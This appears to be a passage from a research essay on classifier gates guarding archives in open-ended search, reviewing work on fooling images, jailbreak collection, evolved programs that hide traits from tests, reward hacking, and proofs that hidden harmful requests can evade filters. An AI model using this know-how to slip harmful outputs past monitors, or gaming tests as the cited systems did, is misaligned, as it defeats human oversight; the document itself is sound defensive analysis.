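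Every error here was a miss, since the test let through exactly the organisms that Ofria had built it to remove. The feedback was also only a verdict, because each organism either survived the test or didn't, with no score to improve. In both respects the experiment resembles a gate on an archive more closely than most later work does. But copying faster is the one trait that selection always favors in a population of self-copying programs, so the forbidden trait had a constant advantage outside the test. The test also accurately measured how the organisms behaved inside it, but they behaved differently elsewhere, like the saved Git hook that did harm only in a later session.

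Tests of ordinary programs have failed in similar ways. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty code, gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment in which an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which that program and all its peers received perfect scores. If an archive runs programs before screening them, one artifact could likewise spoil the test for the others.

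### Confident verdicts far from the training examples

The best-known evidence about learned classifiers comes from image classification. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites against image classifiers, as described earlier, with a cell for each category and the classifier's confidence as the performance measure.

The experiment used a classifier of handwritten digits that misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary examples. The search started from random noise and altered pixels at random. Within 50 generations, each run had produced images that the classifier identified as every digit from 0 to 9 with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked like static to a person.

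The same method did much worse against a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had a picture that scored 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then changed how the search encoded pictures, using a small network to compute each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns. With this encoding, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. People still could not recognize most of the pictures.

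Both runs used the same classifier, so how reliable it appeared depended heavily on how the search made its variations. Passing a test against random alterations is therefore weaker evidence that a gate is reliable. Many current searches use a language model to rewrite whole artifacts. These variations are coherent from the start, so they are probably closer to the patterned pictures than to the static.

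Nguyen and colleagues suggest an explanation that applies well beyond pictures. These classifiers learn p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x, and so divide up the whole space of possible pictures, including the vast parts that contain no training examples. A picture can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region but far from any real starfish. The linear probe from the previous section has the same problem. Its score depends only on how far the activations lie in one direction, so it can be extremely high or low where there were no training examples.

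A model that also learned p(x), the probability of encountering picture x, could lower its confidence when classifying improbable pictures. No such model worked well on large photographs at the time. Applying the same correction to an archive's entry test would also exclude much of what a divergent search is meant to find, because those results are often improbable.

Some of the results favor the first position. The search had most trouble with dogs and cats, which had far more categories in the training set than other subjects. One explanation is that the classifier had learned these animals better from more examples. If so, more data would make other categories harder to fool too. The other is that a picture can hardly score high for one breed of dog without also scoring high for similar breeds, which would hold it back whatever the classifier had learned. (Retraining on the evolved pictures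 also helped the photograph classifier, though not the digit classifier.)

The experiment also suggests how much a second classifier helps. Nguyen and colleagues took pictures evolved against one photograph classifier and showed them to another that differed only in its random starting values. The two classifiers gave the same label 64% of the time, but both were at least 99% confident in it only 6% of the time. Two classifiers of different designs gave the same label only about 20% of the time, though that is still far above chance with 1,000 categories.

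However, when the search optimized the average score of three differently designed classifiers, it still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories after 4,000 generations, and the median confidence was 65.2%. An extra classifier therefore seems to protect best when the search isn't rewarded for that classifier's score. An operator could keep one classifier out of an archive's gate and use it only to inspect what the gate has accepted.

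In all these errors, the classifier accepted pictures into categories where they didn't belong. A similar search could presumably fill a "harmless" category with strange artifacts too. But most of the evolved pictures were meaningless, and a classifier that calls a meaningless artifact harmless is usually right. The experiment shows that a classifier's high confidence means little far from its training examples. It doesn't show whether artifacts that work and do harm are at all common there.

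### Wrong labels in a growing archive

ACES, a system for inventing programming puzzles, provides an example of what happens when a search builds on a classifier's mistake, which neither the organisms nor the pictures show. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues built ACES on MAP-Elites and describe it in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (2023). Each cell stands for a combination of programming skills from a list of 20. A language model receives three stored puzzles as examples and writes a new one for a chosen cell. A second model makes 50 attempts to solve it, and the system discards the puzzle if they all fail. A labeling model then decides which skills the puzzle requires, and this determines its cell.

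In preliminary experiments, the writing model often produced a simple, generic puzzle with a description that listed all the requested skills, and the labeling model labeled the puzzle to match the description. The system then placed the puzzle in a cell for a rare combination of skills. Because it drew examples from such cells more often, later puzzles had the same sort of misleading description.

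*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising episodes from machine learning, adds that most of the cells filled up in this way, so the archive looked diverse but was mostly irrelevant code with wrong labels. It reports that this happened in a trial that started from only three puzzles. The remedy was to hide the writing model's comments from the labeling model and to have a separate description written without any mention of the requested skills. Pourcel and colleagues say that this reduced the problem, and they warn that any search that optimizes feedback from an AI model can have the same problem.

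This is the clearest support for the claim that an archive multiplies a classifier's errors, because the wrong label itself caused a poor puzzle to be chosen often as a parent. However, the error concerned the kind of artifact rather than its harmfulness, so it was neither a miss nor a false rejection. The writing model was also told to aim for particular skills, and naming them was an easy way to appear to comply. A search with no instruction to look safe would lack that prompting.

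*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a chatbot answer unsafely, so that its developers could train it to refuse them. The first version scored each prompt by the probability, as estimated by a safety classifier, that the chatbot's response was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts so unusual that they misled the classifier as well as the chatbot. The classifier marked safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

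Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison. A language model acts as judge, reading the chatbot's responses to the new prompt and the stored one and deciding which is more unsafe. It does this several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decision is used. They tested this method against a version of the search that used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The archives built with Llama Guard's scores contained more successful prompts than the judge's archives according to Llama Guard, but fewer according to GPT-4, which neither search had used. The score-based search also stalled early, because nothing can replace a stored prompt that already has the maximum score of 1.

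On 100 pairs of prompts and responses from the project, Llama Guard agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (83%). Yet a search that optimized Llama Guard's score still ended up with worse prompts. A developer who checks a classifier only against human labels on a fixed sample could easily miss this kind of weakness.

A separate computer security experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of the error. An automated judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict on whether each result was malicious. By the end, it had labeled all 100 entries in the archive malicious for each of four target models, while human experts found between 80% and 94% of them malicious. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between the judge and the experts rather than an effect of selection.

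Pairwise comparison isn't enough for a gate, because the gate has to reject unacceptable artifacts, and the less harmful of two artifacts may still be unacceptable. The gate could reject any proposal that the judge rates as more harmful than its parent, but harm might then increase through many small steps that the judge rates as ties. Comparing each proposal with a fixed set of borderline examples would be safer than comparing it with its parent. Ofria's final remedy had a similar advantage, since it compared organisms with their ancestors and not just with the previous generation.

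In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model the deliberately one-sided task of writing training data that would make a small model misaligned but would pass a screen similar to Anthropic's own. Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

### What cryptography can prove

Better classifiers may not fix all these failures. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some settings no efficient filter can work.

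Their main theorem concerns filters that read a user's request before a language model answers it. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can shrink the exponent and get the answer almost at once. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and that extra computers don't help. (A toy case has n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4 and reach 16 directly.)

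In the proof, such puzzles hide harmful requests in text that is statistically almost the same as innocent text. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and recover the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot separate harmful requests from innocent ones. The theorem is that such a model exists for any source of sufficiently varied innocent requests.

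The gate on an archive checks finished artifacts, so a further theorem about outputs is more relevant. Ball and colleagues show that for any language model, one can construct an altered model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm by which the altered model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the original model's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, so the theorem would still apply to a gate that took an hour on each artifact. The main theorem would not, because it assumes that the filter is much faster than the model.

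The theorem about outputs, however, requires more than time-lock puzzles. It also requires a generator specially constructed to hide things and a kind of harm that no efficient program can detect from the output. The proof supplies this harm through an imaginary oracle that solves the puzzles and declares the result harmful, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, and that filtering outputs is trivial wherever harm is easy to judge.

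They reply that weaknesses that once looked contrived have led to real losses. In 2016 an attacker took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical oddity. This reply is good where there are attackers, but much weaker for a search that alters artifacts without trying to hide anything, because random changes have a negligible chance of assembling a valid encrypted message.

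Ball and colleagues prove that no filter outside a model can come with a guarantee that covers every possible model and every possible kind of harm. Their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe goes further than this proof. The miss rate on ordinary texts, images and programs could still be high or low, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

### What the searches were rewarded for

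The main reply to the second position is that most of these searches encouraged outputs that misled the classifier, in a way that a search using the classifier as an entry test would not. In the picture experiment and the first version of Rainbow Teaming, the classifier's confidence was the measure of performance. In ACES, the label decided where a puzzle went and how often it served as an example. The Claude model that wrote the training data was explicitly told to get past the screen.

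With score feedback, a search can keep gaining by producing more of whatever the classifier scores highest. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from OpenAI in which researchers over-optimised a language model for a positive-sentiment classifier's score, and the model steered every story towards a wedding party. With verdict feedback, an artifact that has already passed gains nothing by looking safer.

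Even recent experiments without a deliberate attack tend to reward solutions that the judge scores highly. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tests selection among solutions to small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 writes a batch of solutions, and the best two seed the next batch. Half of each solution's score comes from tests that the search can see and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The experimenters count the solutions that score at least 0.8 but fail a separate set of hidden tests. Hidden tests would also be a good way to study a gate, but an experimenter would have to remove the judge's score from the selection and use only its verdict to admit or reject solutions.

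Selection on a learned judge's opinion can also produce good results. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) used one language model to propose solutions and another to judge them, with no objective measure. The loop produced better and more complex solutions than a single request did. The paper warns that such a search could drift towards solutions that merely suit the judge's biases. It seems a search can make real progress before that happens, if it happens at all.

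The direction of the error matters too. Rainbow Teaming's classifier marked harmless responses as harmful. At a gate, that error would be a false rejection and would put nothing harmful in the archive. A search rewarded for the opposite label would not necessarily run into the opposite error. The chatbots in Rainbow Teaming had safety training, so truly unsafe responses were hard to obtain, and misleading the classifier was often the easier way to a high score. At a gate, the easiest way to be labeled safe is to be harmless, as most artifacts already are. Selecting only for passing the gate does not favor disguised harmful artifacts over plain harmless ones.

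*AI Finds A Way* and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* both collect episodes that surprised somebody. They would probably leave out a search that ran for months against a sound test, so we can't use them to estimate what share of tests fail.

But a test may look sound only because the searches so far have been weak. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to reach a character called the Oracle. Trained with a reward model built from a language model's judgments of progress, the agent succeeded 40% of the time, far better than earlier agents. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters appeared to keep changing shape. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as done. Earlier methods had run in the same environment without exposing this fault.

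The reply also doesn't account for Ofria's organisms, which evolved to look slow without a score or any instruction to do so. A pass/fail test and a steady reward for the forbidden trait were enough. An archive could easily have the same combination if harmful artifacts tend to perform better. The Tencent system, for example, selects for skills that help its agent complete tasks, and a skill that skips a security check or a request for permission may well help it do so more often. Selection would then favor such skills, and the gate would remove only the ones it recognized. If harm brings no such advantage, this evidence is much weaker, and it doesn't settle whether pass/fail feedback is enough when the search rewards only novelty.

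## The case for retraining the classifier as the archive grows

The argument about selection depends on the classifier staying the same while the archive changes. If developers keep correcting the classifier, next month's version may catch an error that spreads through a lineage this month. Sheth and colleagues make the general case for this third position in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which argues that oversight of an open-ended system has to change along with the system.

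### What a safety certificate covers

Their formal argument uses an observer who estimates the harm of future artifacts from what the observer knows at time t:

R(t, A) = E[h(A) | M(t)]

Here h(A) is the harm that artifact A does, and M(t) is the observer's knowledge at time t. An artifact counts as acceptably safe if the estimate is no higher than some limit ε. Certification fails if an artifact at time t′ passes and an artifact at a later time t* does not:

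R(t, A(t′)) ≤ ε, but R(t, A(t*)) > ε

This is a good argument against testing a search once, finding its products safe and never checking again. It is weaker against a gate that checks every proposal, because the formula uses the same observer's estimates for the earlier and later artifacts. That observer can already see that the later artifact is too risky, so a gate using those estimates would reject it. The formula doesn't describe the case where a gate fails, which is when the estimate for a later artifact is low but its actual harm is high. That case again depends on the separate premise that novel harms are harder to recognise.

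Some evidence suggests that early safety is a poor guide to later safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps as they stored their experiences for reuse. The success rate of attacks on them rose sharply in the first stages and stayed high, without returning to its starting level for any model. Safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. These results concern the behaviour of agents, not the accuracy of a classifier, but they suggest that an operator should hold the first audit early.

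### Neighbourhoods, budgets and overseers that learn

Sheth and colleagues propose several ways to keep the search from outpacing oversight. One is to restrict the search to within a distance ε of artifacts already known to be safe. Another is a novelty budget, which limits how much successive artifacts may differ. A third is an overseer that learns alongside the search, adjusts its thresholds as new kinds of artifact appear, and might itself be open-ended. They call these research directions and do not test them.

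A version of the neighbourhood idea does exist for robot controllers. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, starts from a controller that has passed an exact safety test with some distance d to spare, such as the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. If changing the controller's settings by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most L, then every controller within

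r = d / L

of the original is safe in the tested situations, and the gate needs only to measure a distance. When the search reaches the edge of this region, the system tests the new controller and draws a new region around it. On a simulated arm, ten such moves carried the search about 17 times the first radius from its starting point without one unsafe acceptance.

The method worked less well once Scrivens added obstacles. In a typical run, the spare distance fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over the ten moves, and the region became too small to be much use. One run in five accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. This was a favourable setting, with an exact test and behaviour that changes smoothly. Programs and texts have no such L, because changing a single address can turn a backup script into one that sends private files to a stranger.

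Novelty budgets have a different limitation. Small steps add up, so a search that may move only 0.1 units at a time can still be 100 units from where it started after 1,000 steps. The budget limits how fast the archive becomes unfamiliar, which helps only if somebody uses the extra time to check it.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three alternative views. The first is that interacting agents may regulate themselves, to which they reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over long runs. The second is that open-ended search can make other models more robust. They reply that the same search can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The third is that constraints on an open-ended system may be ineffective, or so tight that they destroy its value. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't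 show that an adaptive overseer would avoid either problem.

### One retraining cycle

For an archive's gate, adaptive oversight would mean repeating a cycle like this one:

1. Reviewers audit a sample of the artifacts that the gate has accepted since the last cycle.
2. They label any leaks they find. They also label a sample of rejected artifacts, so that the next classifier can learn from false rejections.
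3. The developers add these labels to the old training data, retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold.
4. They test the new classifier on artifacts that it has not seen, including ones from a fresh search against it.
5. If it does better, they replace the gate and run the new one over the whole archive to catch leaks already stored.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports the last step, concluding that a system must check safety when it admits an update and again when it reuses what it has stored.

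People have used cycles like this for years. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) had people repeatedly try to get offensive messages past a classifier, then retrained it on the messages that got through. These new examples contained less profanity and more figurative language, and the classifiers trained on them were harder to break. The fresh search in step 4 matters because a classifier can learn to correct every mistake it has been shown and still be just as easy to mislead in a new way.

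### The fooling images, round by round

Nguyen and colleagues tested retraining on the image classifiers that their evolved pictures had misled. They added the pictures, all from the encoding that produces regular patterns, to the training set as a new category called "fooling images". They then trained a new network on the enlarged set and ran the search again against it.

The training set for handwritten digits began with 60,000 images and grew by 6,000 fooling images, half from the first generation of the search and half from the last. It grew by another 1,000 fooling images after each later round. The table gives each network's median confidence, in per cent, in the images evolved against it.

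| Network | Confidence | Network | Confidence | Network | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 99.99 | 6 | 99.68 | 11 | 98.62 |
| 2 | 97.42 | 7 | 76.13 | 12 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 99.83 | 8 | 99.96 | 13 | 99.93 |
| 4 | 72.52 | 9 | 99.51 | 14 | 99.15 |
| 5 | 97.55 | 10 | 99.48 | 15 | 99.15 |

Networks 4 and 7 did somewhat better, but each time the next network lost the gain. The fourteen retrainings showed no sign of progress, although fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set by the end.

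The networks had nevertheless learned to classify the kinds of images they were trained on. Network 15 misclassified 95 of 10,000 ordinary digits held back from training (0.95%). With 2,300 held-back fooling images added to the set, it misclassified about 97 of 12,300 (0.79%), so it got only about two of the fooling images wrong. A developer who tested it on those fooling images would have estimated its miss rate at about 0.1%, but a new search could still find images that it confidently classified as digits.

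The photograph classifier gave the opposite result. Nguyen and colleagues added a category of 9,000 fooling images to its existing 1,000 categories, about seven times as many images as a normal category holds. Retraining did not help without this extra weight. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which are simple strokes on a plain background. In a further test that supports this, they gave the retrained network 70 pictures made with the same encoding on a website where people choose which images to breed. People could recognise the objects in these pictures, but the network put 45 of them in the fooling category. It seems to have learned the look of the encoding rather than what makes a picture misleading. A gate that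 did the same would reject nearly two-thirds of the good artifacts in that style.

The photograph classifier was retrained only once, so the experiment can't show whether a second or third search would have found errors in the new network. Both experiments also used score feedback, which probably makes new errors easier to find than verdict feedback would.

### Go programs and language models

The most thorough test of repeated retraining comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but loses to certain odd strategies that beat almost nobody else. They trained an attacker to beat KataGo, trained KataGo against the attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve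 its ordinary skill.

Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and also beat the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last defender, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. It used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

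Retraining therefore made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe from new opponents. All the attackers from the nine rounds used variations on a single theme, which amateur players easily learn to counter. KataGo didn't learn to counter the theme in general, even from thousands of examples. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually achieve this, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. KataGo was still training in 2026, and no published test appears to show a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

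Experiments with language models are more encouraging, but most are short. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn. Over three rounds, the average harm score under five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, which is 76% below the original model's score. However, each round lowered the score by less than the one before. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained the two sides together. Four kinds of fresh attack succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time against the original model, and between 7% and 25% of the time after training.

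*RvB* (2026) shows that a guardrail's measured improvement can depend heavily on the test. Against an attacker that adapted, its guardrails stopped none of the attempts in the first rounds and 45% in the last. Later versions also did better against the attacks of earlier rounds. On a standard public set of attacks, the first version already scored 96% and the last scored 99%. An operator who relied on the public set would have seen only a small improvement. They would not have known that the first version failed against the adaptive attacker, or that the last still missed more than half of its attempts.

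Unlike these attackers, an open-ended search isn't designed to defeat the classifier. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tests a setting closer to ordinary use. Its guards learn from an agent's experience while the agent works, and they reduced safety risks over a long stream of tasks without making the agent less useful.

Retraining the classifier may not undo the mistakes of an earlier version. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied language models trained to score well on a reward model, which is itself trained to rate their answers. When developers retrained the reward model each round, the language models exploited its faults less and less, but the gains also diminished. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Runs that started from other points often failed to recover from early mistakes. An operator who retrains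 the classifier but keeps the old archive is in much the same position, because the archive still contains whatever the earlier classifier wrongly admitted.

### What an audit can find

In the Go and image experiments, the developers could make as many failures as they had time for. In an archive, reviewers first have to find them. Suppose that a share q of the accepted artifacts is harmful. The chance that n artifacts picked at random include no harmful ones is

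(1 − q)^n

If a share q of accepted artifacts is harmful, the probability that a random sample of n contains no harmful ones is about (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If reviewers check 10,000 accepted artifacts and find nothing harmful, the harmful share is probably below 3 in 10,000. An archive of a million could still contain 300 harmful artifacts.

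At the rates in the first section's example, where 5 in 100,000 accepted artifacts are harmful, that archive would contain about 50. An audit of 10,000 artifacts would find none of them 61% of the time. Showing that the harmful share is below 5 in 100,000 would take about 60,000 reviews with no harmful artifacts found.

Finding enough leaks to train on is harder still. Nguyen and colleagues added 1,000 failures to the training set in each later round. An archive with 50 leaks can't supply that many even if people read all of it. False rejections are far more common in that example, so audits can easily supply training data for making a classifier less strict, but little for lowering its miss rate.

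If there are few leaks to train on, developers could turn each one into a new written rule and have a language model generate many examples from it, much as Anthropic does with its constitution. They could also run an automated attacker against the gate, though the attacks that succeed may not resemble the leaks that an undirected search produces.

Reviewers can also focus on the artifacts most likely to be leaks. Suppose an operator has a second classifier that isn't used in the entry test, and it flags 1% of the archive, including 40 of the 50 leaks. Reviewing those 10,000 artifacts would find 40 leaks, while a random sample of the same size would find 0.5 on average. But both classifiers missed the other ten leaks, and retraining on the 40 may not help the entry classifier catch leaks like those. The operator still needs a random sample to estimate how many such leaks there are.

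Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of harmful artifacts, the upper bound on leaks after a clean audit rises from 300 to 375. If they wrongly condemn one harmless artifact in 1,000, then 10,000 random reviews will produce about ten false leaks and, on average, half a real one. Retraining on those labels would mostly train the gate to reject harmless artifacts.

An audit also covers only what was in the archive when the reviewers sampled it. If the search has since produced new kinds of artifact, the 3/n limit doesn't apply to them. This is the most useful form of Sheth and colleagues' point about certificates, and it means reviewers have to sample each new batch separately.

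### The price of a stricter gate

Developers who find a leak will be tempted to tighten the threshold. How much this costs depends on how well the classifier separates the two kinds of artifact. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses a standard model in which the scores of harmful and harmless artifacts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres Δ widths apart. For the best possible classifier,

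1 − f = Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + Δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The gate in the first section's example, with a miss rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 1%, corresponds to Δ of about 3.97. Changing only its threshold gives the following rates.

| Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 40% |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially in the tails, but each further reduction in misses typically means rejecting more harmless artifacts than the last. Retraining can improve this tradeoff if it increases Δ by teaching the classifier to use evidence it had ignored.

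Scrivens argues that retraining can't escape the problem in the long run. If harmful and harmless proposals overlap in everything the classifier can see, then at each step n

1 − f(n) ≤ C · m(n)^β

for some constants C and β, with β below 1. Suppose an operator wants the miss rates to add up to a finite total over an endless run, and so makes them fall faster than 1/n. For any schedule in which they fall as a power of n, the acceptance rates for harmless proposals then also add up to a finite total, so the gate ends up accepting almost nothing. This holds however often the developers retrain. They would also run short of labels. Scrivens estimates that such a gate needs a training set that grows faster than n², while reviewers working at a steady pace supply labels only in proportion to n.

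However, the theorem requires the total risk of an endless run to be finite, which few operators need, and its bound does not account for how rare harmful proposals are. The theorem also assumes artifacts described by continuous numbers, and Scrivens says it may not apply to discrete ones, which would include texts and programs.

In the accompanying experiment, the search altered a robot controller with 240 settings over 500 steps. A fixed classifier accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, so it was hardly better than guessing. A classifier that Scrivens retrained every 50 steps accepted 1% of safe changes and 2% of unsafe ones, because it rejected everything after step 42. The first retraining was scheduled for step 50, so retraining may not be the cause. 81% of the changes were unsafe, so a classifier could be right 81% of the time by rejecting all of them. In an archive whose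 proposals are mostly harmless, the same mistake would lead a classifier to accept everything.

Work on minimal criteria shows more directly how strictness affects a search. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim* (2020) evolved houses for a game in the style of The Sims, using novelty search, which rewards artifacts only for being different. Without a minimal criterion, the search found more novel houses than with one, but the difference was small. Average quality was far lower, at 0.033, although the criteria required only 0.1 or 0.2. Some restriction can even help. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

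However, *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) points out that if the criterion is so strict that nothing the search finds meets it, the search becomes effectively random. The paper avoided this by starting with a loose criterion and tightening it gradually, which is roughly what a gate does if each retraining makes it stricter. But these criteria measured quality directly, so they never rejected a good house or robot by mistake. The experiments therefore show the effect of restricting a search without the added effect of errors in applying the restriction.

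Wrongful rejections hinder the search more when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose a valuable discovery lies at the end of a chain of 50 harmless artifacts, each bred from the one before, and the gate wrongly rejects 5% of harmless proposals. If the rejections are random, the search can retry each failed step and needs about 53 proposals instead of 50. If the gate always rejects certain kinds of artifact, retrying doesn't help. When each step has an independent 5% chance of being such a kind, only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of such chains can be completed. At a false rejection rate of 1%, about 61% can be.

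A classifier's errors usually follow patterns, so the second case is probably more realistic, though a search can often reach the same discovery by another route. The photograph classifier that learned to reject a whole style of picture shows how retraining could block many routes at once. Audits of rejected artifacts take few resources and can catch much of this if operators carry them out.

### Safety, speed and novelty

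Sheth and colleagues call the overall trade-off an "impossible triangle". They say that an open-ended system cannot maximize safety, speed and novelty at once, and that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users share skills through a public registry. Within 60 days of launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and the registry had more than 5,400 skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there.

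This argument has not been tested, because the OpenClaw figures include no measure of novelty and there is no slower registry to compare them with. The word "necessarily" is also too strong. Anthropic made its chatbot classifiers much cheaper to run with no sign that they became easier to break, so a system with room for improvement can become faster without becoming less safe.

A weaker version of the claim is convincing. Reviewers can check only so many artifacts in a day, so a faster search leaves a smaller share of its archive audited. When the search produces more novel artifacts, reviewers and the classifier have less past experience to rely on. Researchers have measured parts of this, such as the small loss of novelty in the evolved houses, but nobody appears to have measured speed, novelty and safety together. This would require running the same search at several speeds and thresholds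 with a fixed number of reviews, then counting the leaks and the distinct kinds of artifact.

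## Does a search for novelty work against the classifier if nothing rewards harm?

Ofria's organisms got past his test because copying faster always helped them. A search that rewards artifacts only for being different gives harmful ones no such advantage. People who think a well-built classifier can keep harmful artifacts out would therefore expect the search to find the classifier's errors about as often as chance would. People who think selection will find those errors reply that rewarding difference is enough to lead the search to them, because the classifier is least reliable on artifacts unlike its training examples.

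Both could be partly right. The harmful share of proposals, h, and the miss rate, m, can each rise even if nothing rewards harm. Whether the gate contributes to the rise depends on what the search receives from it.

### No feedback, verdict feedback and score feedback

In the simplest case, the classifier's past verdicts don't affect what the search proposes. The search might breed from a private archive of everything it has made, while the classifier decides only what goes into a second archive for users. The miss rate can still rise as the search moves on, but the search would have taken the same path without the classifier.

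With verdict feedback, the search receives a yes or no for each proposal and breeds only from accepted artifacts. The verdicts carry very little information. The gate in the first section's example accepts 98.9% of proposals, so its verdicts are highly predictable and carry about 0.09 bits each on average (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit). Verdicts affect the search mostly by preventing rejected artifacts from leaving descendants.

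Score feedback gives the search each proposal's harm score as well as the verdict. Suppose the gate rejects any score above 0.5, and two proposals score 0.9 and 0.6. Under verdict feedback, both are equally useless to the search. With the scores, the search can identify the second as closer to passing and use it as a parent for new proposals.

With some commercial classifiers, the operator doesn't have this choice. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail don't expose an explicit score. For classifiers built on language models, the operator can derive a rough score from the probabilities of the output tokens, though Kang and colleagues see no clear evidence that these are calibrated estimates of harm.

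Withholding the classifier's score may not be enough. If the search favors parents whose offspring usually pass, each parent's record becomes a crude score, because a parent far from the boundary will have a better record than one close to it. An operator who wants the search to receive only pass/fail verdicts should also check how it chooses parents.

### What novelty rewards

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines an artifact's novelty by how sparse its neighbourhood is in a space of behaviours. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), which evolved pictures of spaceships, used the usual measure, the average distance d from an artifact x to its k nearest neighbours:

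ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ)

This formula has no term for harm or for a classifier, so a harmful artifact and a harmless one get the same reward if they are equally far from their neighbours.

A novelty search can produce harmful artifacts more often than random generation does, even if nothing rewards harm. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) mapped where different searches went in simulated robot tasks. Searches that selected for performance explored a narrow region, while every version of novelty search covered the space more evenly. With even coverage, the share of proposals that are harmful depends more on how much of the space harmful artifacts occupy than on how often random generation produces them. Suppose harmful artifacts make up 1 in 1,000 random proposals but occupy 50 of the 1,000 cells on a map. If a search spread its proposals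 evenly over the cells, 5% would be harmful, fifty times the random rate. If the map put all harmful artifacts in one cell, the rate would fall back to 1 in 1,000. So h depends partly on how the designer chose to describe the artifacts.

The gate can make this worse by keeping cells empty. Suppose only harmful artifacts fit those 50 cells. At the start, they are 5% of the empty cells. Once the search has filled 900 of the other 950, they are half of the remaining empty cells, so a search that targets empty cells will target a forbidden one half the time. Plain MAP-Elites doesn't target empty cells, but they are still the easiest to enter because there is no occupant to beat. If the gate missed 5% of the attempts on a cell, independently each time, it would let a harmful artifact in after 20 attempts on average. A real classifier's errors follow patterns, so some of these cells would probably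 stay empty permanently while others filled almost immediately.

An operator can reduce this attraction by removing from the map any forbidden cells that can be identified in advance, so that filling them earns nothing. For the rest, the search could mark the places where rejected artifacts fell as visited, without using those artifacts as parents. The region would then stop looking new. Marking these places would make the search miss some harmless discoveries nearby, and it would not help in regions where the gate accepts harmful artifacts.

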